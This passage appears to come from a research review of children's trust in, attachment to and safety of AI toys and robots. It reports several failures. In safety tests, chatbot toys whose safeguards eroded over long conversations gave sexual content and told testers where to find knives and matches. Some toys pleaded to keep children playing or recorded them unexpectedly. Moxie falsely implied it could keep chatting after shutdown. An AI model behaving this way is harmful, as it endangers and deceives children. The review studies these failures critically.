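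This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that older children ask a person for personal information, because the questions were different. A voice assistant has no information about an experimenter's private life, while a chatbot's training text contains a lot about why people stare. The children may also have wanted to hear what ChatGPT would say, since they could ask their parents at any time.

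### What happens after a wrong answer

*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) tracked children's trust answer by answer. Over Zoom, 168 American children aged 4 to 7 played a word game with a partner on video, either a woman called Anne or a NAO robot. In each of eight rounds, the child saw a strange object and three made-up names for it, heard the partner's guess, and then picked a name. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each round, a bell or buzzer sounded and the experimenter said who had been right.

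In the first round, 62% of the children chose their partner's word when the partner was the robot and 61% when it was Anne, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Agreement rose as the partner kept being right. After one wrong answer, 57% to 68% of the children in each group still agreed with the partner. After two, agreement fell to between 25% and 43%, roughly the level of guessing, in every group but one. In that group, Anne gloated that she had told the children the wrong word on purpose, and only 7% still agreed with her.

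Overall, the children trusted the robot and the woman about equally. But older children were more likely to keep trusting a robot that apologised for its mistakes than a woman who did the same. This result is exploratory and the estimate is imprecise. If it is right, it matters for generative toys, because a language model can apologise after every error without becoming more accurate.

Children trusted the robot more if they believed it knew many answers, but not if they believed it could think. This fits the earlier evidence that children judge how clever a device is by what it knows.

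The youngest children may be less forgiving of machines than of people. *Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025) tested 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average. They rejected new words from voice assistants and robots that had made mistakes, but generally kept trusting people who had made them. *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant* (Li and Yow, 2024) found a similar pattern among the younger of 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5. The older ones distrusted any source that had been wrong, according to *Robots versus humans* (Asia Research News). In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), three-year-olds even hesitated to choose an accurate robot over an inaccurate person, whereas five-year-olds chose based on accuracy.

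In all these experiments, the children could tell that the source was wrong, because they already knew the right word or because a buzzer sounded. A child at home who asks a device why it rains has no such clue. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*. They asked 310 American children aged 4 to 6 to choose between the voice assistant they knew best and either another child or a teacher. One source always gave a real explanation, for instance that electricity flows to a light when the circuit is complete. The other gave a circular explanation, in effect that the light comes on because someone turned it on.

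The children preferred the voice assistant to both the other child and the teacher. When the alternative was another child, they favoured the assistant about as often when its explanations were circular as when they were real. When the alternative was a teacher, more children favoured the assistant if it gave the real explanations. If the teacher gave them, children split evenly on who was better at science questions. Haber and colleagues conclude that children "seem to ignore" the quality of a device's explanations, but the results with the teacher suggest that they ignore it only some of the time.

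The comparison also favoured the device, because children chose between a brand they knew and a picture of an unnamed teacher. They might have chosen their own teacher more often. The six-year-olds leaned towards the teacher more than the four-year-olds did, the reverse of the age trend in the 2015 study. This may be because four-year-olds are now more used to asking devices, but the people and questions in the two studies also differed.

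### Trusting a chatbot

Research on children's trust in generative chatbots is newer and mostly less controlled. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) gave 63 American pupils, 23 of them about seven years old and the rest aged 12 to 14, a few minutes with a chatbot that discussed only astronomy, dinosaurs and shoes. Most of the pupils trusted it. Some first tested it with questions they could already answer, as Violet had tested smart speakers with questions about sloths. Shandra, a seventh-grader, decided she could rely on the chatbot after it correctly answered questions such as how big a T. rex is.

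But Shandra tested the chatbot only on things she already knew, and she needs it for things she doesn't. Language models tend to do better on well-known facts than on obscure ones, so a few correct answers about T. rex are weak evidence that the chatbot will be right about other things. Earlier research cited in *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) found that children are more likely to trust AI too much on unfamiliar subjects.

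Children who have designed chatbots can describe better ways to check whether one is trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), they trusted a chatbot more when it drew on a known source, when its confidence matched its accuracy, and when it gave the same correct answer each time. They also recognised that trust depends on a chatbot's purpose, so one built to give wrong answers could count as trustworthy if it did so reliably. A preschooler can't easily apply most of these tests to a soft toy, because the toy speaks its answer once and seldom gives a source.

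Children also struggle to recognise a chatbot's writing and pictures when nobody labels them. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, asked 37 children aged 6 to 10 to sort texts and images into those made by a teacher and those made by a "SmartBot". The children were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while adults were right 59% of the time. This matters less for a toy, since a child can hear that the toy is speaking.

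### The doll that said teasing was OK

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested both judgement and obedience with 40 children aged 4 to 10. The study used My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler and cannot move or see. A researcher controlled its speech from a phone.

Each child first watched five short videos on a tablet and said whether something was "OK or not OK". Two questions were moral, about teasing and hitting another child, and three were about conventions: taking out a toy at snack time, standing during story time, and wearing a costume to daycare. Then 12 children played tic-tac-toe with the doll, 14 played with an adult who acted silly and lost at least half the games, and 14 had no partner. All the children then answered the five questions again. For those with a partner, the doll or adult said "OK" to every question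 before the child gave a final answer, but never argued.

The researchers counted how often each child switched from "not OK" to "OK". The table gives the median share of answers that children changed, with the p-value for the comparison with children who had no partner.

| Questions | With the adult | With the doll |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 40% (p = 0.004) | 20% (p = 0.048) |
| Conventions | 67% (p = 0.012) | 33% (p = 0.142) |
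| Moral | 0% (p = 0.208) | 0% (p = 0.033) |

Williams and colleagues conclude that the doll, Cayla, influenced children's moral judgements but not their judgements about conventions. This surprised them, because children usually hold firmer views on hitting than on costumes. One explanation they offer is that children were testing the doll. One child, Jamie, stared at Cayla after it first said "I think it's OK" and answered "Not OK". On the next question, Jamie looked at the doll again, then answered "OK" to that question and the two after it.

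The results do not support such a sharp contrast. The median child changed a third of the answers about conventions with the doll, but no moral answers with either partner. The doll's effect was significant at the usual threshold for moral answers and not for conventions, but that doesn't show that the two effects differed. The researchers made six comparisons, and with a strict correction for that number, only the adult's overall effect would remain significant. The doll probably did lead some children to change their answers, but nobody asked them again later without the doll, so it is unknown whether any of them came to think that hitting was acceptable.

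### The box the children left shut

For the obedience test, a researcher gave each of 31 children a box with a treat in it, asked the child to wait without looking inside, and left the room for five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look. The prompts grew stronger, from a mention of a surprise to "Look inside the box and let's see the treat."

Eight children opened the box early, including six of the 12 with the adult. Children with the adult waited 3 minutes 51 seconds on average. The eight children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds, slightly longer than the 11 whom nobody tempted (4 minutes 53 seconds).

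Several children treated the doll as a younger child who needed to learn the rules. When it suggested looking would be fine, a boy called Casey moved the box further away and said, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty." Another boy, Avery, never changed an answer to match the doll's and often told it off, but later said it always told the truth. The children's ratings of the doll's intelligence and truthfulness were unrelated to how often they gave way to it.

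The doll may have failed largely because it sounded like a toddler while the person was an adult, rather than because it was a machine. A child may take an adult's "go ahead" as permission. The researchers would have preferred to use a child instead of an adult, but thought it unethical to train one to mislead the participants. They expect a device to be more persuasive if it looks or sounds like an adult, or if the child has known it for longer.

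### Three robots and an easy question

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested pressure from a group, rather than the opinion of a single doll like Cayla. It adapted a 1951 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judged which of three lines matched a fourth. The other people in the room were secretly working with Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them in 32% of those rounds.

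Vollmer and colleagues replaced the group with three NAO robots, each 58 centimetres tall. At a primary school in the Plymouth area of England, 22 children aged 7 to 9 did the task after hearing the robots' answers, and 21 did it alone. The robots all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

In those 12 rounds, children working alone made about one and a half mistakes each (87% right), and children with the robots made about three (75% right). When children with the robots were wrong, 74% of their answers matched the robots'. Random mistakes would have matched half the time, because there were two wrong lines. In the six rounds where the robots were right, children with the robots did no worse than those working alone, so distraction alone does not explain the extra mistakes.

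Sixty adults did the same task either alone, with three other people, or with three robots. The people's wrong answers led the adults to make mistakes, and 83% of those mistakes matched the group's answer. The robots had no detectable effect.

The robots had a real but modest effect on the children. The paper's statistics imply that the children gave the robots' wrong answer in about 18% of the 12 rounds, and they would have made some of those mistakes anyway. The experiment doesn't show whether the children believed the robots. They may have doubted what they saw or just not wanted to disagree. Asch found that people resisted the group more when they wrote their answers down in private, but these children answered aloud. Vollmer and colleagues add that the experimenter may have given the robots some authority by looking at them and addressing them by name.

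### Whether the comparison with adults is fair

Adults have little reason to see three knee-high robots with toy-like faces as equals, and people conform more readily to a group they resemble. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that adults might respond differently to adult-sized robots. Other experiments with adults have had mixed results, which also calls for some caution. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), Brandstetter and colleagues also found that adults did not conform to a group of robots, but Salomons and colleagues found that they did in a different task. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) sets out hypotheses for a version of the experiment with industrial robots, which don't look childlike.

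So adults may resist robots only when the robots are small and the answers are obvious. The result for children doesn't depend on whether adults resist, because Vollmer and colleagues compared children who had robots beside them with children who were alone.

A bigger gap is that no children did the task with other children in place of the robots. That would be hard to test because every child but one would have to act convincingly. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschoolers conformed to their peers on both moral and conventional questions, so seven- to nine-year-olds would probably conform to three classmates as well. If they did so as often as they did with the robots, the robot experiment would be evidence of group pressure at that age rather than a particular susceptibility to machines.

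Asch found that people conformed much less when even one member of the group disagreed with the rest. A child whose parent or sibling contradicts a single talking toy is therefore probably under less pressure to conform than a child facing three robots that all give the same answer.

### Toys that can argue back

None of the devices in the 2018 experiments could hold an open-ended conversation. When Casey told Cayla that they had to wait, the doll moved on to its next prompt. A generative toy could answer Casey's objection, offer a reason for opening the box, and raise the subject again the next day.

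The findings on belief are probably the ones that apply best to generative toys. Children already turn to devices for facts, and a generative toy can answer far more questions than a smart speaker. But it may also give them fewer chances to notice errors. The speakers in Lovato's study often failed in obvious ways, giving no answer or an irrelevant one. A language model usually gives a fluent, relevant answer even when it is false, which may mislead users of any age more easily. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes Penn State research in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it was "ridiculously wrong".

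It is less certain that a more convincing device would change what children do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding how much to give. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing, but their donations were no different from those of people who had received no advice. The participants were not children, and a decision about a donation differs from one about a treat in a box. Still, the result resembles the case of Avery, who called Cayla truthful but ignored what it told him to do.

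Generative toys may also put less pressure on children than a scripted doll does, because they often back down. The toys in Seattle accepted the children's claims and apologised when accused. Such toys are more likely to agree with a child's mistaken view than to change the child's mind.

Casey left the box closed, but that offers only limited reassurance about toys that give dangerous advice. An adult had just given him a clear instruction, which he could weigh against the doll's suggestion. A child whose toy suggests something risky may never have heard an adult say anything about it.

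## Do children become attached to AI toys, and is that harmful?

Some children grow fond of a talking robot within days, and some are upset when one stops working. Most of the evidence comes from school-age children and from robots that work differently from the soft toys now on sale. No study has measured whether attachment to an AI toy causes young children lasting harm.

### Parents, teddy bears and imaginary friends

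In developmental psychology, attachment usually means a young child's bond with a caregiver. The child goes to the caregiver when hurt or frightened, protests when they are separated, and explores more boldly when the caregiver is near. None of the research here shows a bond that strong with an AI toy. Attachment to a toy means a weaker but lasting fondness that leads a child to seek the toy out, take comfort from it and mind losing it.

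Children can become attached to a teddy bear or blanket that comforts them when they are away from a parent, which psychologists call a transitional object. The child imagines everything the bear says, and with an imaginary friend, the child makes up the body as well. A generative AI toy, however, answers in words the child did not choose, may remember what the child told it, and can stop talking if the company that runs it closes.

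The bond also resembles a parasocial relationship, a one-sided attachment to a figure that cannot return it, such as a television character. The campaign group Fairplay considers talking toys more complicated because they reply.

*Shall I Trust You?* examined how children's bonds with their caregivers related to their trust in a human or robot partner. Securely attached children tended to trust the human more, but they regained lost trust in the robot faster. The paper suggests that they forgave the robot more easily because they had no emotional bond with it. This explanation is a guess, and children have little time to form a bond during a short game.

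### How researchers measure closeness

Researchers usually measure closeness, which is easier to ask about than attachment. In *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*, Van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020) developed a short scale and tested it on 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11. The children rated five statements about the robot NAO. Three were about whether the robot was a friend, was becoming one, or felt like one, and the other two were about whether the child felt at ease with the robot and whether they suited each other.

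Bars of increasing height illustrated the five possible answers. The researchers avoided smiley faces because a smile might make one answer seem nicer than another.

The researchers asked about friendship because "closeness" is too abstract for children. But a child may call someone a friend after playing together for ten minutes, so a high score does not show that the child would miss the robot. The same team's scale for perceived social support is closer to measuring attachment. It includes the statement "If I were in trouble, I could count on Nao". Neither scale is meant for preschoolers. The team chose older children partly because close friendships start to develop in middle childhood.

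Most research has also been too brief to detect a lasting bond. In *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (2019), van Straten, Peter and Kühne reviewed 86 studies and found that 60 had taken measurements at only one point in time. The median study had 27 participants.

### After the first few weeks

In the largest study to follow children at home, their interest in a social robot faded quickly. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) collected data six times from 321 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 who had a Cozmo robot for eight weeks. Few children rejected Cozmo at the start, but their acceptance of it fell over time, most sharply after two to four weeks. Their main reasons for not using it were competition from other toys and a lack of motivation. According to the University of Amsterdam (2022), the decline surprised the researchers because children tend to be drawn to other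 kinds of technology.

Children can use a robot less without caring about it less. In *The Effects of Social Presence and Familiarity on Children–Robot Interactions*, 14 children, about 11 years old on average, met a companion robot on four days and reported more rapport with it after repeated meetings. But four days is well short of the point at which the Dutch children lost interest.

In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) give the best evidence that children can stay fond of an AI toy even when they use it much less. In 2021 they studied 20 Toronto-area families who had bought Luka, a small robot that reads picture books aloud, for a child aged 3 to 6. Four years later they interviewed 19 of these families. Eighteen still had the robot, and the other had given it to a cousin's child. The children had used Luka much less after the first year, but eight of them called it a friend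 or part of the family. Nine-year-old Lucas said, "I know he's a robot, but I would feel sad if he was gone."

When one family let their Luka robot's battery run flat, their nine-year-old son cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" He calmed down once the robot restarted. Ten children suggested that Luka had feelings or got lonely, though usually with a sheepish laugh. Another child, Mira, seemed attached to Luka much as a child might be to an old teddy bear. She kept it on a shelf with her storybooks and special toys and said she liked knowing they were there.

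Many parents also kept Luka because they saw it as a souvenir of their child's early years, and one said that discarding it would feel like throwing away a gift. The interviewers asked directly about feelings, which may have led families to express more affection than they otherwise would have. Luka does not hold open-ended conversations. A generative toy that does might keep children interested for longer, but nobody has followed young children with one for even eight weeks.

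### The closing of Moxie's maker

Unlike the Luka families, families who owned Moxie could not keep their robot for as long as they liked. Moxie was a $799 talking robot for children aged 5 to 10, released in 2020 by the American company Embodied. It had large green eyes and a voice like that of a boy of about eight (Yang, Ma and colleagues, *I don't Want You to Die*, 2025). After "missions" in which child and robot got to know each other, Moxie told jokes, played games and chatted about the child's interests and emotions (Axios, *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters*, 2024).

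In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round. It expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days.

HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug* explains that Moxie depended on remote servers to run its language models and KidFilter, which checked that conversations stayed on suitable topics. When Moxie launched, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 90% of the processing took place on the robot itself. But a robot can do most of its processing on board and still be unable to talk without the rest. Each conversation also cost Embodied money, which nobody would pay once the company closed.

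Embodied's *Closing FAQs* offered no refunds, but said the company would try to prioritise purchases from the last 30 days if it or its assets were sold. The terms of service let the company end the service at any time without notice. Some families had bought the robot in instalments and probably still had to pay them, according to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*.

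### What families and children heard

Parents posted videos of children crying as they learned that Moxie would stop talking. In one, quoted in CCCB Lab's *Technogrief*, a father explains to his daughter that the company has run out of money and that somebody might buy it. He tells her to play with Moxie "as much as you can".

Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure "in an age-appropriate way". The letter was written in the name of the "G.R.L. (Global Robotics Lab)", apparently part of the robot's backstory.

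Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes a video in which an owner called Heather asks Moxie whether to keep it on her shelf after the company turns it off. Moxie replies in favour because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together", which would have been impossible. When she says she loves it, it replies, "I love you too," and asks if she would like to share a special memory before they say goodbye. A six-year-old might take the answer about the shelf as a promise, where an adult can overlook the mistake.

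In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) analysed Embodied's announcements and owners' reactions online. They conclude that parents had to handle both the technical problems and their children's feelings because Embodied had planned no proper goodbye. They recommend that companies design the end of a robot's life as carefully as its introduction.

### What became of the robots

The robots lasted longer than Embodied had first predicted. The company had told owners that nobody could replicate its cloud services locally, but former members of its technical team then built OpenMoxie, a program that lets a family's own computer replace the servers. Embodied announced in its *OpenMoxie Release* that the servers would close by 30 January. To keep a Moxie working, a family had to download a final update before the servers closed, then install and configure the program. Embodied provided no technical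 support and directed owners to a Reddit forum.

OpenMoxie let owners keep their robot working if they knew about it and were able to set it up. Yang and colleagues consider it damage control, because it was technically difficult and came with little notice. It is unknown how many families got it working, or how many still have a robot that no longer works.

### How strong the evidence of grief is

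The videos are good evidence that some children were distressed, but they cannot show how common that distress was. In August 2025, Yang and colleagues searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and found 11 different videos directly about the shutdown, although Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. Other families may have kept their children's grief private, and some videos may have disappeared before the search, but few parents would have filmed a child who wasn't upset.

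Yang and colleagues then showed four of the videos to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. The adults most often blamed the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were split over whether anyone should have to keep such a service running. They gave these opinions after watching four minutes of selected clips of distressed children. Yang and colleagues also state that losing a companion robot is far more traumatic for children than for adults, but they did not measure grief in either group.

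No study followed the Moxie children to find out how long they were upset. Even lasting grief would not prove that the friendship had been bad for them, since children also grieve for pets. But the loss was more avoidable than a pet's death. One participant in the survey suggested making basic functions work without the company's servers, and a planned farewell would not have required new technology.

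### Toys that say "I love you"

Another argument is that the friendship itself misleads children, even if the toy never breaks. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with technology, told an audience in October 2026 that chatbots' use of the first person "has got to go" (Daniel, 2026, *Children, AI, and chatbots*). She objects to toys that say "I love you" because there is no one there to love the child. *This use of the first person in chatbots has got to go* (Collins, 2026) presents such declarations as a danger to children.

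The Amsterdam experiments give mixed evidence on whether such honesty weakens the bond. Children felt less close to a robot when it described its own lack of human capacities, but an adult's explanation made little difference. Children might therefore still become fond of a toy that never said "I". Such a toy would also be poor at playing a dragon or a shopkeeper. A narrower rule would let a toy speak as a character in a game but stop it from sincerely claiming to love the child, although a language model would not always distinguish the two.

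Critics also worry that a toy can learn what pleases a particular child. According to CORDIS, the European research project CHILDROBOT studied more than 1,600 children aged 8 and 9 and found that their friendships with robots depended partly on feeling that the robot understood what they were thinking. A toy that remembers a child's horse and asks about it could strengthen that feeling, though this is an inference from older children and mostly preprogrammed robots.

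Common Sense Media argues that constant availability, personalised replies and the label "friend" can create dependency in young children. *AI Literacy Learning Should Start Early* (Gallagher, 2026) quotes its wider concern that an "always-agreeable" companion will make real relationships seem difficult by comparison. Common Sense Media tested products but did not follow children over time, so it can document these features but not their effects. Children in Seattle became hostile towards toys that agreed with nearly everything they said.

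### Features that prolong play

Some features make it harder for a child to stop playing. Gabbo kept talking when Evie tried to put it to bed, the toys in Seattle kept suggesting activities, and Grok pleaded with consumer testers to continue. The first two behaviours may not have been deliberate, since a model instructed to be cheerful and offer games will tend to do so at bedtime too, but the effect on a tired child could be the same as if they were.

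Other features encourage a child to come back. Moxie began with missions that helped the child get to know it, and many toys store memories. Some companies also charge for continued access. Common Sense Media found that some toys marketed as always-available companions limited free use to 30 hours a month. If a child has grown fond of such a toy, cancelling the subscription may feel to the child like losing a friend.

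Robots can also prompt children to care for them. *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot* (2022) investigated which care tasks children would do regularly, with the explicit aim of building a lasting connection and keeping the robot in use. Caring for something can be good for a child, and Luka's flat battery shows that a robot can prompt caring feelings without a feature designed for it. But designing a toy to seem lonely when neglected would use the child's kindness to bring the child back.

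None of this research tested whether these features make preschoolers play longer. Evie soon lost interest in Gabbo anyway. A trial could test this by comparing two versions of the same toy, one that says goodbye when asked and one that suggests another game instead.

### Secrets and time with other people

A child who confides in a toy may not go to an adult who could help. Children do tell devices about their feelings. Joshua told Gabbo he was sad, and some of the Luka children treated the robot as a listener who would not judge them. However, most of the Scottish pupils did not tell their smart speakers secrets.

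To show that confiding in a toy harms a child, researchers would need to know whether the child would otherwise have told an adult. None of the studies here examined that. Some toys' apps provide transcripts, so a parent might also learn something they would not otherwise have heard. That could help a child who is being bullied, but it would betray the trust of a child who thought the toy could keep a secret.

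It is also unknown whether AI toys reduce the time young children spend with family and friends, because nobody has measured that time before and after a child gets one. *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026) presents this as a leading risk, and most of the parents interviewed about AI in pretend play shared the fear. It is plausible, since children could spend the time they give to a toy with other people instead. But the toy might replace television, or children might bring a parent into the game, as children in London tried to do.

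### Old affections and possible benefits

One reply to critics of AI toys is that children have always bonded with toys, as the physician Dana Suskind acknowledges. Most people who loved a stuffed animal grew up without trouble, and Luka's place on Mira's shelf suggests that children can outgrow a favourite robot too. Suskind nevertheless thinks technology that imitates human interaction may affect a developing brain differently, and says its long-term effects are unknown. Stuffed animals don't respond to children, so past experience with them can't settle what those effects will be.

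Much of the affection may also be play. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) analysed discussions among 4,172 users of Character.AI, a website of chatbot characters. About half of the users were aged 13 to 17. The paper argues that researchers are too quick to say that young people see AI as a best friend, when many use it as a game, a diary or a way of coping. But these users were older than the children who play with AI toys, and especially keen, since they discussed their hobby online. A teenager who has written a character knows that it is fictional, while a four-year-old hugging Gabbo may not. The best evidence that young children's affection is play is the sheepish laughter of the Luka owners, but they were at least seven when they were interviewed.

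The case for benefit is strongest for children who find other people difficult. *Designing a Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term In-Home Use* (2020) describes autistic children who had a robot called Kiwi at home. Seven got on well with it, and one refused it, saying "No Kiwi." One girl, who had talked mainly to adults at school, wanted to talk about Kiwi there and began to speak more with other pupils. A boy's parent said he had no friends at school until Kiwi led him to talk to people more.

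These reports run against the fear that AI toys crowd out friendships, since the robot gave the children something to talk about. But they come from parents, and a child may also make friends just by settling into a class. According to Fortune (2021), Moxie's maker claimed similar benefits for neurodivergent and socially isolated children, but a manufacturer's account of its own testing is weak evidence.

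Losing a robot may be hardest on the children who benefit most from it. Two of the children with Kiwi worried about it leaving. A psychologist interviewed by heise online said that any break in routine puts enormous stress on autistic people and often worsens their symptoms, so replacing Moxie with another robot would not help. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), some children became very close to a robot within a week. Before his family kept a robot for a year, one father wanted to know what breaking that relationship might do.

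### Less room for imagination

Tracy Gleason, a psychologist at Wellesley College who studies imaginary companions, worries instead that a talking toy leaves children too little to make up. Children can change an imaginary friend's age, gender or interests whenever they like, but they could not change Hello Barbie's. "She is who she is," Gleason told Vlahos. Fairplay similarly argues that a child decides what a teddy bear says and uses it to work through an idea or try out a role, whereas Hello Barbie asked most of the questions and could abruptly turn the conversation to fashion.

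A study of preschoolers by Kahn and colleagues gives some direct support to the worry that AI toys could reduce pretend play. The children animated a stuffed dog, moving it as if it were alive, far more than a robot dog that moved by itself. But they may have been investigating the unfamiliar robot before starting to pretend with it.

The effects of this over a childhood are unknown. Gleason told Science Friday that imaginary companions help children develop a theory of mind, so a toy that displaced them could affect that development. Nobody has checked whether children with AI toys invent fewer imaginary companions or play less imaginatively with their other toys.

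Gleason was speaking in 2015 about a doll with a fixed script. A generative toy can play a pirate when asked, if its instructions allow it. ToyTalk let children choose a toy's personality and powers. Part of her objection does not apply to these toys, but the child still cannot decide what the pirate says next.

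## How safe do AI toys seem to children, and how safe are they?

Children judge a device's safety mostly by how it looks, how it behaves and what their parents think of it. But testers have found the most serious faults in what toys say during long conversations and in what they record, so a toy can seem safe to a child and still fail a safety test.

### What children find creepy

For *Laughing is Scary, but Farting is Cute* (2019), Yip, Sobel and colleagues asked 11 children aged 7 to 11 what makes a technology "creepy". The children belonged to KidsTeam UW, the Seattle group that later tried out Curio's toys. In four 90-minute sessions during 2018, they built creepy devices that people would still want to buy, judged 12 imaginary devices and 10 real ones, and designed devices that people could trust. They judged each device by standing along a three-metre line from "creepy" to "not creepy"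 and explaining their choice.

The researchers chose the word "creepy" because it describes something that might or might not be dangerous, unlike "scary", which describes a clear threat such as a monster chasing someone. Daniel, aged 10, said that creepy was "long-term" and scary was "short term".

The children mainly feared physical harm and losing the people they depended on. They often talked about devices that might kill them. They also worried that a device might take them away from their parents, imitate their parents or take a child's place in the family. After seeing Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, nine-year-old Sushi wondered whether her parents might "want Pepper and not me".

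Five features made the children suspect a device of being dangerous:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Deception | A robot vacuum cleaner calls a child in a parent's voice |
| Ominous appearance | Pepper is tall, has no legs and has eyes like cameras |
| Lack of control | Alexa interrupts a conversation |
| Unpredictability | A device laughs at night |
| Mimicry | A device listens to a child in order to take over the child's life |

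Vague answers also made the children uneasy. Daniel had noticed that a voice assistant would ring his mother when asked, but when he asked whether it would kill him in his sleep, it said that it couldn't answer. He wanted it to say no, and the reply left him with the uncertainty that he found creepy, even though an engineer may see declining a strange question as the cautious choice.

The children rarely worried about companies collecting their data, even when researchers asked leading questions about it. Like the Scottish pupils with smart speakers, they did worry about strangers listening or hacking, and they imagined a stalker or a robber. Nearly all the children wanted to own Woobo, a cuddly robot with a microphone and an internet connection, because it looked so cute, but two of the children said that something "too cute" might be hiding something sinister.

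Earlier research that Yip and colleagues cite suggests that children can be wary once they realise a toy is listening. Children aged 6 to 10 who played with Hello Barbie and a talking dinosaur did not always feel comfortable telling the toys secrets.

The children also relied on their parents' judgement. Most said that their parents did not use creepy technology, and eight-year-old Alejandro said a device would be fine if his mother was "okay with it". Raymond, aged 7, whose family covered its laptop cameras, worried about robbers and hackers watching through them. A child's belief that a device is safe may therefore reflect the parents' opinion more than the device itself.

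These 11 children came from one area, knew one another well and had up to four years' experience of designing technology with adults. The researchers also based the imaginary devices on themes from the first session, such as mimicry and lack of control, so the same themes were likely to come up again. The study is good evidence of how these children reasoned about threats, but it can't show how common each fear is.

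### Different fears about generative AI

Children in an American school had quite different worries about chatbots. *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes three one-hour lessons with generative AI, held in spring 2024 for 37 pupils aged 9 and 10. The pupils tried six chatbots for purposes such as homework, cooking and songwriting, and discussed when a person's judgement would be better.

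The children's main fears were about learning less, getting caught and failing later in life. Ava said pupils who had AI do their homework would get no practice. Ora thought they might be expelled, and Finn predicted they would end up unemployed and starve to death.

The setting probably explains much of the difference. These pupils discussed homework in a classroom lesson led by their teacher, whereas the Seattle children had to imagine creepy devices. Age may matter too. According to research reviewed by Yip and colleagues, children typically fear strangers up to about age 5, monsters and intruders from 6 to 9, and betrayal and losing friends from 9 to 12. Neither study included preschoolers, so the findings may not apply to younger children's fears about AI toys.

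The pupils also drew up their own criteria for rating the chatbots. The common ones were accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity and how friendly or emotionally responsive a chatbot was. Privacy and safety were not among them, so a child who rates a chatbot highly may never have considered whether it is safe.

The AI toys that children tried in Seattle in 2025 had several features that the earlier group had called creepy, such as ignoring requests to stop, but the children mostly responded with frustration and teasing, not fear. They were uneasy about the combination of a soft body and a clever voice, which Dangol told UW News was "both interesting and disturbing for the kids". A toy that fails in front of friends may be too silly to be frightening, but a child alone with it at night could react differently.

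### PIRG's tests of chatbot toys

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) was the first of the US PIRG Education Fund's annual safety reports to include AI toys. Adult researchers asked the toys about subjects that a children's product should avoid, and continued the conversations to see whether the safeguards held. All three toys in the published results told them where to find dangerous household objects such as knives and matches, according to TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* (2026).

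The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, which discussed sex at length. The testers wrote in their report, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), that one toy introduced sexual ideas they had not mentioned. Two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. FoloToy then suspended sales of its AI toys.

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) gives results for five of them:

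| Toy | Result in 2026 | Earlier result or company action |
|---|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Gave sexual content, listed places to find knives and explained how to light a match | Not given |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Gave sexual content and said where to find knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags | Gave sexual content in 2025; Alilo said it was carrying out a detailed review |
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off unsuitable conversations, including long ones | Failed in 2025; FoloToy temporarily suspended sales |
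| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversation whenever it was on | Not given |
| Ropet Kamomo | Listened whenever it was on and took photographs unexpectedly | Not given |

Alilo's bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, is the clearest case of a failed repair, since Alilo knew about the problem and had a year to fix it. The maker of the Kumma bear improved its toy's safeguards considerably within a year. In November 2026, TechRadar described Kumma as withdrawn from sale, but the suspension was temporary, and PIRG tested the bear again that year.

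In both toys that produced sexual content, the safeguards became less reliable as the conversation went on. A likely reason is that the manufacturer's rules make up a shrinking share of the prompt, and any unsuitable reply already in the prompt makes another more likely. A filter that checks each reply by itself may also miss a topic that develops gradually.

A parent who tries a toy for five minutes before wrapping it will see it at its safest. Long conversations are a fair test of a toy's safety, because manufacturers want children to keep talking and some toys encourage them to.

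The test does not show what share of toys on sale would fail. PIRG did not choose the seven toys at random, and even if it had, two failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site in November 2026, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings promoted toys for children as young as three but gave age settings of 16 to 18.

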